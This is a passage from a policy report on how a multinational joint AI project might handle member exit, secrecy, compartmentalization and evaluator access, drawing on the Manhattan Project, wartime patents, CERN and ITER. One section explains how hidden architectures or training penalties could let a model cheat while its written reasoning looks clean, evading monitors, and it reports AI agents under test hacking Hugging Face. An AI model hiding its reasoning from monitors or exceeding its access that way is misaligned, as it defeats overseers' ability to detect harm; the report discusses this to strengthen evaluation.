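The October terms contained another useful idea. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone had declared it, limits on computation would apply to the resulting models. An outsider can check the size of a training run more easily than he can check what its engineers remember. In plain words, a surviving clause for a joint AI project might read:

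1. *Scope.* The duty covers the project's weights, code and data, and every method on a confidential register, whether someone has it in a file or in memory. It does not cover published information or general professional skill.
2. *Duration.* The register gives each method an end date, which reflects how quickly such know-how ages. The duty to protect weights lasts until the project releases them. Information that would help someone build a weapon stays secret indefinitely.
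3. *Notice.* When a member gives notice or the others vote to suspend or expel it, its access to restricted work ends that day. Its other rights and its payments continue until exit takes effect.
4. *Return and deletion.* Within 30 days the member returns the project's equipment, deletes all copies, destroys its key shares and lists every place where it stored them.
5. *Companies and staff.* They sign secrecy agreements with the project before they get access. The member promises not to order, pay or help them to break these agreements after exit.
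6. *Inspection.* For five years the member reports every training run above an agreed size and lets neutral inspectors examine the code and records.
7. *Penalty.* Each member pays a deposit when it joins and accepts in advance that an independent tribunal can take some or all of it for a breach. It waives immunity for this purpose.

The register would make it easier to show what a person had been told, but anyone who stole it could use it as a guide to the project's secrets, so each compartment should keep its own part. The inspectors should not work for any member's laboratory, because they would see the departing state's own inventions. They might still miss a small post-training run on a model that someone else had released.

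The tribunal should be able to take the deposit if the departing state refuses an inspection or hides a large training run. Either would be much easier to prove than the use of a remembered method. For the deposit to deter a breach, its size multiplied by the chance of losing it must exceed what the state expects to gain. If a breach is worth $6 billion to the state and the chance of a penalty is 30%, the deposit has to be more than $20 billion, or 4% of the $500 billion that Leicht estimates his project would cost. If inspections doubled that chance, the deposit would have to be more than $10 billion. A government that thought its survival depended on having its own frontier model might give up either sum.

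Claimants have collected money from a hostile state this way before. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Iran hostage crisis, $1 billion of Iran's frozen money went into an account with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. A tribunal in The Hague heard claims against Iran, and successful American claimants received payment from that account. Iran had promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s. A joint AI project should therefore collect the whole deposit at the start and keep it in a neutral bank.

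The bank could return the deposit in yearly installments after a state withdraws, as the protected secrets lose their value. Forfeited money should not go to the remaining members, because that would give them a reason to expel a partner and then accuse it of a breach.

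## How long withheld know-how keeps its value

When a joint AI project withholds a training method from a departing member state, it mainly gains time, because the state will probably work the method out or get it from somebody else. How long the method is worth keeping secret depends on how long that would take.

A state that leaves without a method could do its own research, wait for someone to publish, hire people who know the method, or copy it from a product that uses it. Withholding the method delays the state only until the first of these succeeds, which can be much sooner than the average time for any one of them. If each of the four takes 20 months on average, has the same chance of succeeding each month and doesn't depend on the others, the average wait for the first success is about 5 months.

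Hiring may be the cheapest way to get withheld know-how. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at about $350,000 a year. A state that offered ten times as much could employ twenty of them for $70 million a year, a small sum compared with the cost of the chips. It would still have to find people who knew the method and were willing to move.

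The time needed to train a model doesn't count toward the value of secrecy, because even a state that left with the whole recipe would still have to train the model, which might take three months.

### A recipe that saves a factor of ten

Suppose the project withholds methods that together cut the computation needed for a model by a factor of 10. On the day it leaves, the state needs 10 units of computation for a result that the project gets with 1. If the methods available to the state improve by a factor of g each year, it needs 10/g^t units after t years. It matches the withheld recipe when g^t = 10, which gives a delay in years of:

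t = ln 10 / ln g

If a recipe reduces computation by a different factor, that factor replaces the 10. If g is 6, a tenfold saving is worth about 15 months, a hundredfold saving about 31 months, and a twofold saving less than 5 months.

If the state also doubles its computing capacity every year, the delay falls from 15 months to 11. But the project will probably have improved its own methods by then. If both sides improve at the same rate, the state remains 15 months behind even after it has matched everything the project withheld at exit.

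### How fast methods improve

Nobody knows g with much confidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the eight-month halving time mentioned earlier, using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. The 95% interval is about 5 to 14 months. An eight-month halving time gives a g of about 3× a year, for pretraining only.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put 38 benchmarks on one scale and compared models' abilities with the computation used to train them. Its central estimate is that better methods made training 6 times as efficient each year. To separate better methods from more computation, the team needed families of models trained with the same recipe, and it had enough data on only three. Estimates across those families ranged from 1 to 50 times a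 year.

The fastest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, including their post-training. For each level of ability, the researcher tracked the least computation any model had used so far to reach it. That minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a factor of 60 in an average that gave more weight to the levels the researcher trusted more.

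| Estimate | Improvement per year | Time to match a tenfold saving | Time at the ends of the stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 25 months | 17 to 47 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 15 months | 7 months to never |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 10 months | None given |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 7 months | None given |
| MIRI, expectation for the following year | 20 times | 9 months | 5 to 40 months |

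MIRI's figures are closest to a departing state's position because they show how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of performance falls. But they may be too high. A small model trained on a large one's answers looks very efficient because the count leaves out the computation that went into the large one. Developers also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which can raise their scores without an equal gain in general ability.

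Rates of improvement estimated from a few data points can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. At that pace, training efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. The article's best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the real rate is between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, the withheld recipe would be worth exactly one year of progress.

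### What the open-weight gap measures

Another way to judge how long a lead lasts is to compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

Later estimates of the gap vary by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about 7 months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, reported in September 2026, and 6 to 7 months for cyber skills, reported in October. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of 4 to 7 months when it tested the cyber skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. A September 2026 Mozilla report estimated a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

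The most recent tracking found for this report is more favorable to open models. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarizes work by the engineer Sebastian Raschka up to December 2026, in which open-weight models generally trailed closed models by two to six months when released. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far open models lag, since developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Part of that difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for private tests, and faults in their systems can lower the scores.

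These figures are a reasonable guide to how long a stolen copy of the weights would stay valuable. If the project's model were level with the best closed ones, a state that took the weights could probably have downloaded a model about as good within four to ten months. The figures are a much poorer guide to how long a single secret would stay valuable. A model's score reflects its data, its chips and hundreds of methods, so a developer can match the score without discovering a particular method, or know that method and still fall behind because it lacks chips.

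The gap also leaves out the time before release, which for leading models is months, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). In August 2025, for example, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. Finally, the open-weight frontier is the best result from many developers, several of whom can buy access to the closed models. One state working alone would probably take longer to catch up, especially if the project didn't sell its model to the public.

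### How reasoning models stopped being a secret

In November 2023, press reports described an OpenAI method called Q*, which could apparently solve some school mathematics problems. On September 12, 2024, the company released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but it didn't publish the recipe and showed users only a summary of the reasoning.

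DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, just over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. It published the weights and a paper explaining its training method, so anyone with enough chips could start from a working example. The method rewarded the model for answers that a program verified as correct. The paper also described two approaches that had failed.

The secret lasted 130 days if counted from the release of o1-preview, or 14 months if counted from the first press reports, and OpenAI's staff must have known about the method before the press did. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but says it didn't fully catch up. Open-weight developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

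Other breakthroughs have spread at a similar pace. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. It suggests that, as with the four-minute mile, people may put far more effort into achieving something once someone has shown it is possible.

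A joint project could delay that moment by keeping its best models internal, but this would not delay it for the project's own members. An engineer on the data team might never learn how the post-training team taught the model to reason, but would notice that it could reason. That engineer's government would then know which problem was worth its researchers' time.

### When small advantages matter more

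The formula treats a method as equally useful at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes experiments in which the benefit of better methods grew with the amount of computation. According to Epoch AI, switching from the LSTM, an older network design, to a modern transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the factor would exceed 20,000, but this extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at about 10^18.

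If gains do grow with scale, outside researchers may take longer to find the project's best methods than the rates above suggest. A university laboratory could test a method on a small model, see almost no benefit and drop it. The opposite mistake is also common. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many improvements "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

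A short lead could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the departing state starts six months behind at the ordinary pace of research. The project's AI agents triple its pace, while the state's weaker agents speed up its work by half. After a year, the project has done 36 months' worth of research and the state 18, so the state is now 24 months' worth behind. Epoch AI similarly argues that leading companies could widen their lead because they can run more of the best models for their own research, even if the gap in computing stays the same.

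It is unclear how strong this effect is today. According to Epoch AI's *Publications* page, the institute tried six models, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Research may also depend so heavily on chips for large experiments that faster thinking helps less than the example assumes.

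A few months of secrecy can be valuable even without a runaway lead. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack. If the project found a way to make models much better at such work, keeping it secret for several months would give software companies time to speed up the delivery of their fixes.

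### A leaver with few chips

Secrecy may add little protection against a state that lacks the computing capacity to use what it knows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Few states could match that spending on their own.

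A state with 7% of the project's computing capacity is behind by a factor of about 14, even if it knows the whole recipe. If methods improve sixfold a year, they would take about 18 months to make up for that. If the state also lacked the recipe, which is worth another factor of ten, it would need about 33 months. By this calculation, secrecy still adds its usual 15 months, but the delay matters only if the state intends to train a frontier model. Secrecy adds less if the recipe's benefits appear mainly at large scale.

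Even running a model can be too expensive. The downloadable version of Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Cottier, who studied how the methods behind GPT-3 spread, concluded that costly training and withheld weights can slow the spread considerably. Where those barriers are missing, developers must rely more on keeping their methods secret. The project should therefore guard its methods most strictly from members with their own large data centers.

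### What ages slowly

Exact training settings and code tuned for particular chips probably lose value fastest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes such optimization as never-ending, because hardware and model sizes keep changing. Even perfect knowledge of one cluster may be of little use to a departing engineer working on the next generation of chips.

Data that experts wrote for the project should keep its value longer, because a competitor would have to pay other experts to write similar data. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement-learning environments, and suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. If so, a state without a large data budget would catch up more slowly than the formula implies.

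Records of large experiments should also lose value slowly, since only developers with thousands of chips can repeat the experiments. Research judgment may keep its value longest, as long as the person who has it keeps training models.

A project could set its end dates accordingly, for example by protecting exact settings for one year, most training methods for two, and expert data and the records of its largest runs for five. Two years is close to the slowest central estimate for a tenfold saving, which is 25 months, and is the upper end of Ord's guess about how soon an AI developer's key ideas would leak. When a method reached its end date, the project could open it to all staff, so that most compartments would contain only recent work.

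## What compartmentalization costs in research speed, safety and trust

Even if every compartment contained only recent work, the divisions would hamper a joint AI project from its first day, while the benefit would come only if a member left. Nobody has measured this harm in an AI laboratory. The best-known estimate for any laboratory is from the Manhattan Project, by a physicist who had fought its managers for years.

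### Szilard's eighteen months

On December 10, 1945, Leo Szilard, one of the first physicists to see that an atomic bomb was possible, told a Senate committee that unnecessary secrecy had delayed the bomb by at least 18 months. When a senator asked about the delay, he said the bomb could have been ready "about the spring of 1944 according to my best guess".

Szilard's main example was from before the Army took charge. Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea* that Szilard blamed compartmentalization for the Americans' failure to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. British scientists, who were free to put "2 and 2" together, told Washington in mid-1941. Szilard thought the Americans should have known by the fall of 1940.

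Szilard had set out the details the year before the hearing in a memorandum, *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944). He wrote that he and Enrico Fermi were studying fission at Columbia University while the chemist Harold Urey was studying how to separate isotopes there. From the fall of 1940, Szilard wrote, the rules kept the two groups from exchanging views freely. His group had made the relevant nuclear measurements but did not realize that a small bomb could be made from the material Urey hoped to separate.

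The memorandum describes other losses of the same kind. Szilard did not know that Urey's project had a uranium compound from which he could have made pure metal cheaply, so a better process started in 1942 instead of 1941. He also had to stop talking to the physicist Edward Teller, who had no clearance. He believed this caused a six-month delay in recognizing how pure plutonium had to be.

These examples are specific enough to take seriously, but they don't obviously add up to 18 months. The gap between the fall of 1940 and the middle of 1941 is about nine months, and some of the later delays may have overlapped. Szilard also complained that the work had too little money until the end of 1941, so an earlier insight might have gone unused. He blamed other delays on bad management, including four months lost on an unsuitable contractor.

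His judgment was not always good either. He gave the Hanford reactors and the gaseous diffusion plant at most about an even chance of working, and both worked. He also wrote that no scientist in history had betrayed a government he worked for in wartime, although according to Ord, Klaus Fuchs was already doing so.

After Szilard testified, the committee's chairman had an Army captain take the transcript to General Groves in case he wanted to reply. Groves usually defended compartmentalization as efficient, or, in the Nuclear Museum's phrase, "Stick to your knitting!" In an interview the museum published, he recalled Conant warning him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. That might explain why Szilard complained, but it doesn't show that Szilard was wrong about the delay. A better answer would have been that Groves took over in September 1942, more than a year after the British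 had supplied the missing conclusion.

The historian Stanley Goldberg thought that accounts of the Manhattan Project gave the scientists too much credit. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) presents Groves as understanding that their work was crucial but only one of many critical parts. Goldberg had once pictured Groves as a bumbling official obsessed with procedure, but by 1995 he considered him "a genius at putting large organizations together", according to *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (Isenstein, 1995). Groves divided an enormous job into manageable pieces and combined the results into a bomb in less than three years.

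That record doesn't show how long the work would have taken without compartments. But Goldberg and Szilard could both be largely right, because they were interested in different stages of it. In 1940 nobody knew which facts belonged together, so a rule that separated two groups at one university could hide the central idea from both. By 1943 most of the effort went into building plants to a known plan, and a pipefitter at Oak Ridge did not need to know about plutonium. Frontier AI research is probably more like the work of 1940. As Szilard pointed out, nobody can tell in advance who will invent the method that makes the old ones obsolete, so a project can't know which important conversations its compartments have prevented.

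### Eleven thousand secret patents

The Second World War also provides better statistical evidence on how secrecy affects invention. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could suspend a patent and order the inventor to keep the application secret. Anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison, and there was no appeal. The office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and canceled nearly all of them on November 30, 1945.

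*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) used these orders to study two kinds of loss. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because most stayed secret after the war.

Gross first compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Companies that had received secrecy orders on a larger share of their wartime applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government research contract. Some of the companies that stopped patenting may have continued their research.

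He then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret inventions. Officials chose the most important inventions to hide, and those would have attracted more attention anyway, so Gross compared inventions kept secret for different lengths of time. Almost all the orders ended together, so an invention from 1940 could remain secret for five years, while one from early 1945 was usually free within months. He compared each with ordinary patents filed in the same year and field. After that adjustment, among companies without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940.

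Most of the lost work would have followed within a few years. Patents kept secret for less time were cited more often by inventions filed three or four years later, but the difference then faded. About 10% of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but their share caught up in later ones.

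The secrecy orders also apparently kept the public from learning much about the inventions they covered. Gross tracked technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and found that their use in other patents and in books jumped in 1945, when the orders ended.

He found no detectable loss of later citations for companies with government research contracts, which could ask permission to share a secret invention with a reliable partner. This is encouraging for a joint AI project because controlled exchange may have preserved most of the benefit of openness, though these companies also differed in having a government customer.

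The study can't be used to estimate how much compartments would slow an AI laboratory. Gross measured the effect of hiding inventions from outsiders, whereas compartments hide work from colleagues. The orders also took away the right to sell the invention, which would itself discourage inventors. Citation records begin only in 1947, so he could not count earlier work that built on the secret patents.

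### OpenAI's tents

The most direct evidence from an AI company, which is also the weakest, is City AM's July 2025 article *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. It reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". Only staff formally admitted to a project could see or discuss its work, and senior employees could be shut out of each other's projects. OpenAI had used the system for its o1 model. City AM reported that tenting had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

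The article is a secondhand account that names no affected employee and gives no figure for the delay. Staff may notice an hour spent waiting for permission more than the benefits of the restrictions, such as a prevented leak or a meeting they didn't have to attend. OpenAI also released o1 well ahead of its competitors' reasoning models, though it might have released it sooner without the tents. If Reuters's later account of a code repository shared across many projects is right, these divisions did not cover the whole company.

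The report is consistent with HP Labs staff's account that marked source code lengthened one project. Together they suggest that internal secrecy causes some delay. Neither account can show whether that delay is 1% or 20%, a difference that matters a great deal to a joint project.

### What evaluators may see

Compartments can also keep information from the people who assess whether a model is dangerous. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies were preparing to let evaluators work inside their offices.

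In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over what those evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One described proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. These replies leave much room for dispute, because to judge the risk, an evaluator may need the information a company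 most wants to protect.

An investigation earlier that year is one example. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

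OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from METR and Redwood's report. The two evaluators stood by the findings, praised the access they eventually got and said their other edits had removed nothing important. But they also said they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, and an evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

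Anthropic later offered METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. It told its employees to share information with them, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, one of these categories was "model architectures".

In a more bitter dispute that autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of leaking information about its model architectures to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had been at Redwood. Security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear.

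OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers broke "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and they deny giving confidential information to anyone outside. Balesni says the company had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Korbak says disappearing messages are ordinary security practice. OpenAI replied that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

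Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it. A spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone leaked a secret, but the effect on other employees may be the same either way. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside evaluators or raise safety concerns.

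### How a hidden design can hide a risk

Safety staff read a reasoning model's written notes for signs that it is cheating or planning something harmful. The three researchers had been worried about architectures that could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations that nobody can read. Such a model might perform better, and its notes might look as tidy as before, but they would reveal less of what led to the answer.

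Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model will deceive its users when that helps it succeed. She reads thousands of transcripts and finds no deception. If the transcripts would have exposed such behavior 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 1%. If the model does most of its reasoning internally, and the transcripts would have exposed the behavior only 30% of the time, the probability is still about 7%. The transcripts are the same in both cases, so she needs to know something about the architecture to judge how reassuring they are.

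Evaluators also need to know how the model was trained. If a post-training team penalized the model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat, the model may have learned to cheat without writing the plan down. An evaluator who doesn't know about the penalty could take the absence of written plans as evidence that the model is honest.

Evaluators who can only query the model can measure what it does, but they need information from the pretraining and post-training compartments to judge whether their tests could have missed something. A joint project could easily overlook this and make evaluation a national module, because the staff seem to need only permission to query the model.

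The evaluators could send written questions to those compartments instead, but Szilard described a case where this went badly. The Chicago scientists were asked how far apart reactors should be to be safe, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could think of and answered ten miles. He wrote that they would have given a very different answer if someone had asked them to balance safety against the labor and time required. An AI evaluator could instead get an answer that is too reassuring. If she asks whether the model writes out its reasoning, the honest answer may be yes, but she may not know to ask how much of it the model writes out.

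The more reliable solution is a small review team that can read every design. This would undo part of the protection, since a reviewer who understood the whole recipe could take it home. The project could recruit reviewers from non-member countries with no plans to train a frontier model. It could also employ them permanently, so that they wouldn't have to go home if a government withdrew.

Compartments also reduce the number of people who know enough to object. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first making surrender terms public. According to the Nuclear Museum, few people at any site knew enough about their work to consider signing. An AI engineer who sees only data filters could work for years on a model without learning of dangerous abilities that another team knew about.

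### Second-class members

Staff find it harder to accept a compartment closed to their whole national contingent than an ordinary need-to-know rule. A German engineer who can't see the post-training code because her job doesn't require it has the same status as a Canadian in the same job. If the Canadian can transfer to post-training and she can't because she is German, the project is showing her that it trusts her less, however well she has behaved.

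The early American uranium program restricted some foreign-born scientists' access to its work. Szilard recounts that in June 1940 officials dissolved an advisory committee after one meeting because some members had not been citizens for long. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist who later designed the cooling system for the Hanford reactors, asked to be released from the uranium work and stayed away for about six months. In November 1940, the government's contracts with Columbia specified that Fermi and Szilard should learn nothing about a centrifuge project.

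Szilard writes that Fermi afterward waited for others to ask for his help instead of taking the initiative. Szilard himself was so discouraged that he didn't write up his 1939 measurements of uranium-235. He believed that if Urey had known of them, and had expected support for isotope separation, they would have calculated that a small bomb was possible. By his account, the government never learned this because it had kept a less important secret from him. By early 1944, he wrote, one could almost chart morale in Chicago by counting the office lights still on after dinner, and "the lights are out".

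The suspicions could also be badly wrong. The New York Review of Books quotes a military intelligence report that called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German". Fermi was not a fascist, and Szilard was terrified of the Germans. Groves had agents keep watching Szilard in 1943 despite what he called "the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

Later research on companies suggests the same. Borpujari (2021), in *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, describes Hannah's 2005 study of high-technology firms. Employees who had access to secrets and had to follow strict rules for handling them felt more obliged to protect them than employees without access. Hannah attributed this to people responding to signs of trust. If that holds for national contingents, closing one compartment to a country's staff could make them less careful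 with what they learn in the others. But the study relied on employees' reports of their own feelings, and none of them worked under a government that might recall them.

Unequal access can make staying in the project less attractive to a member government. A state that pays a quarter of the costs but sees only three quarters of the recipe gets less for its money than a partner that sees everything, and it may conclude that the others expect it to leave. But missing part of the recipe would also make it harder for that state to continue alone. Britain's decision to build its own bomb suggests that governments don't always wait until going alone is practical.

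In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force the shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which raised similar doubts among allies. Export controls divide people by nationality, and under US rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national can count as an export even when both people are in the United States. According to Leicht, the motive was domestic cybersecurity, and officials did not seriously consider the effects on allies, which he describes as "fear, disorientation, alienation". He wonders which countries would join a coalition of their own "after another Fable episode or two".

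Leicht still thinks negotiating access to American models is better for most countries, and his account is only one commentator's view of how allies felt. But it illustrates how a rule can push partners away even if it isn't aimed at them. A joint project that closed its post-training work to Japan after a theft in Canada could have the same trouble explaining its decision to the Japanese government.

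Restricting every member equally would help. In the earlier scheme for Canada, Germany and Japan, each country lacked one part of the recipe, so none was the only one under suspicion. The project could also be open about having secrets. Borpujari uses "open secrecy" to mean telling people that something is secret, what kind of thing it is, or part of its content. A member that knew which subjects were closed to its staff, why, and until when might resent the restriction less than one that kept discovering locked folders.

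### A break-even test

A rough test shows how much research time the project can afford to lose. Let p be the chance that a member leaves, D the number of months that compartments add to the leaver's catch-up, s the share of research time they cost and T the length of the project in months. Compartments gain more expected time than they lose only if:

p × D > s × T

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a member leaves, compartments would delay that member by 6 months, and the project lasts 36 months. The expected gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 months. To be worthwhile, the research time lost to compartments must stay below 1.2 ÷ 36, or 3.3%. In a 40-hour week, that is 80 minutes per researcher for requesting access, waiting for it and repeating what another team has already tried.

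| Chance of exit | Delay to the leaver | Largest affordable loss over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 1.7% |
| 20% | 6 months | 3.3% |
| 20% | 15 months | 8.3% |
| 50% | 6 months | 8.3% |
| 50% | 15 months | 20.8% |

The 15-month figure comes from the delay formula for a tenfold saving. It assumes that the departing member takes none of the methods behind that saving, which is unlikely if its staff worked in several teams. If Szilard was right that compartmentalization delayed the Manhattan Project by 18 months, a 20% chance of exit would justify that delay only if compartmentalization set the departing member back by more than 90 months.

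The project should apply the test to each compartment separately. Suppose that hiding the weights file from researchers takes up 0.2% of their time and would delay a leaver by 2 months. The project would lose about 0.07 months for an expected gain of 0.4, so the restriction is clearly worthwhile. Hiding the architecture from infrastructure engineers might delay a leaver by 6 months but take up 10% of research time. The project would then lose 3.6 months for an expected gain of 1.2. The delays from different compartments don't add up, because a leaver can work on several missing parts at once.

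Protection against outside spies could justify a larger loss of research time. If there is also a 30% chance that a foreign intelligence service would otherwise steal the recipe, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 44%. With the same 6-month delay, a loss of up to 7.3% of the project's research time would then be justified.

The formula also treats a month lost by the project as equal to a month lost by the leaver. A project that feared what a former member would do with a frontier model might value each month of the leaver's delay three times as highly as a month of its own, which would raise the limit from 3.3% to 10%. A project racing a hostile rival might instead give more weight to its own lost months, since each one would help the rival whether or not a member ever left. The formula also leaves out the risk that evaluators miss a danger because they couldn't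 see the design, and one such mistake could matter more than any number of months of delay.

Finally, the test treats p, the chance of exit, as fixed, though members who resent the restrictions may be more likely to leave. Suppose a member that left with the full recipe would cut the project's lead by 12 months, and compartments would reduce that loss to 6. With a 20% chance of exit and no compartments, the expected loss is 2.4 months. If compartments take up 2% of research time, or 0.72 months over the project, their benefit disappears once resentment raises the chance of exit by eight percentage points, to 28%.

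## Open sharing at CERN and ITER as the alternative

A joint AI project could avoid many of these problems by giving every member all the results. Evaluators could then read every design, and teams would not exclude engineers because of their nationality. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the ITER fusion project come close to this. CERN publishes its results for everyone, while ITER mainly shares them among its members.

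### CERN's duty to publish

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), limits the laboratory to pure and fundamental research. It bars CERN from any involvement in work for military requirements and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. The British foreign ministry's copy, FCDO (1960), shows that both rules were in the original text, before the 1971 amendments.

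The duty to publish covers only CERN's own results. Member states must help scientists and scientific information move between countries, but a government can withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. Britain and France could therefore belong to CERN without opening their weapons laboratories to the other members.

Even at CERN, outsiders can read new papers from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) for free but may wait years for the data behind them. In 2020 the four main collaborations at the LHC, CERN's largest accelerator, agreed to start releasing data to outside researchers about five years after recording it, so that the physicists who built the detectors have time to analyze it first. In 2022 CERN adopted a general open-science policy that also covers papers, software and hardware designs.

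### Who gets a license at ITER

The ITER agreement's annex on information and intellectual property sorts inventions and know-how by where they came from. Background intellectual property, such as a company's established way of welding steel, existed before the agreement or comes from work outside it. Generated intellectual property comes from the ITER work. Whoever creates it normally owns it, but must license it to the other members for certain uses.

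| | Publicly funded fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free license for every member | License on terms at least as good as other customers get | Owner decides |
| Background that ITER needs | Free license for every member | Owner should try to offer a license | Owner decides |
| Confidential background that ITER needs | Owner should try to supply the component or a paid license | Owner should try to supply the component or a license | Owner decides |

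The central ITER Organization can use confidential background information for free to build, run and repair the reactor, but must protect it. This rule matters a great deal to manufacturers because members supply most of the reactor as finished components. A Japanese company, for example, can deliver a magnet without having to teach its Korean competitors how to make one. A fusion company in Brazil, which is not a member, has no right to these licenses, though it can read what the project publishes.

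Suppose a joint AI project adopted the same rules, a French company brought its own data-filtering software, and the project's staff invented a better post-training method. Every member could use the method for free in public research and could get a license to use it commercially. The project could run the French software, but the other members' companies could not demand a free copy. A member that later withdrew would keep its licenses, as at ITER.

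The limits on use would be harder to enforce in AI than in fusion, where a commercial power plant is easy to distinguish from an experiment. A university and a company can train their models with the same method, and a university's research model can become a product in a few weeks.

### What holds members when nothing is secret

If every member already has the results, a member gains no knowledge by leaving. The project also has no secrets to protect, so it can focus on making membership worth keeping.

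CERN holds its members together mainly through money and equipment. Its treaty requires notice of withdrawal but has no rule about the knowledge a departing state takes with it. The governing council can require states to take part in a research program for a minimum period, with a limit on the program's spending during that time. A state that joins late has to pay toward equipment the others have already bought, even though it could have read the results for free. If CERN closed, any surplus would go to the states that were still members.

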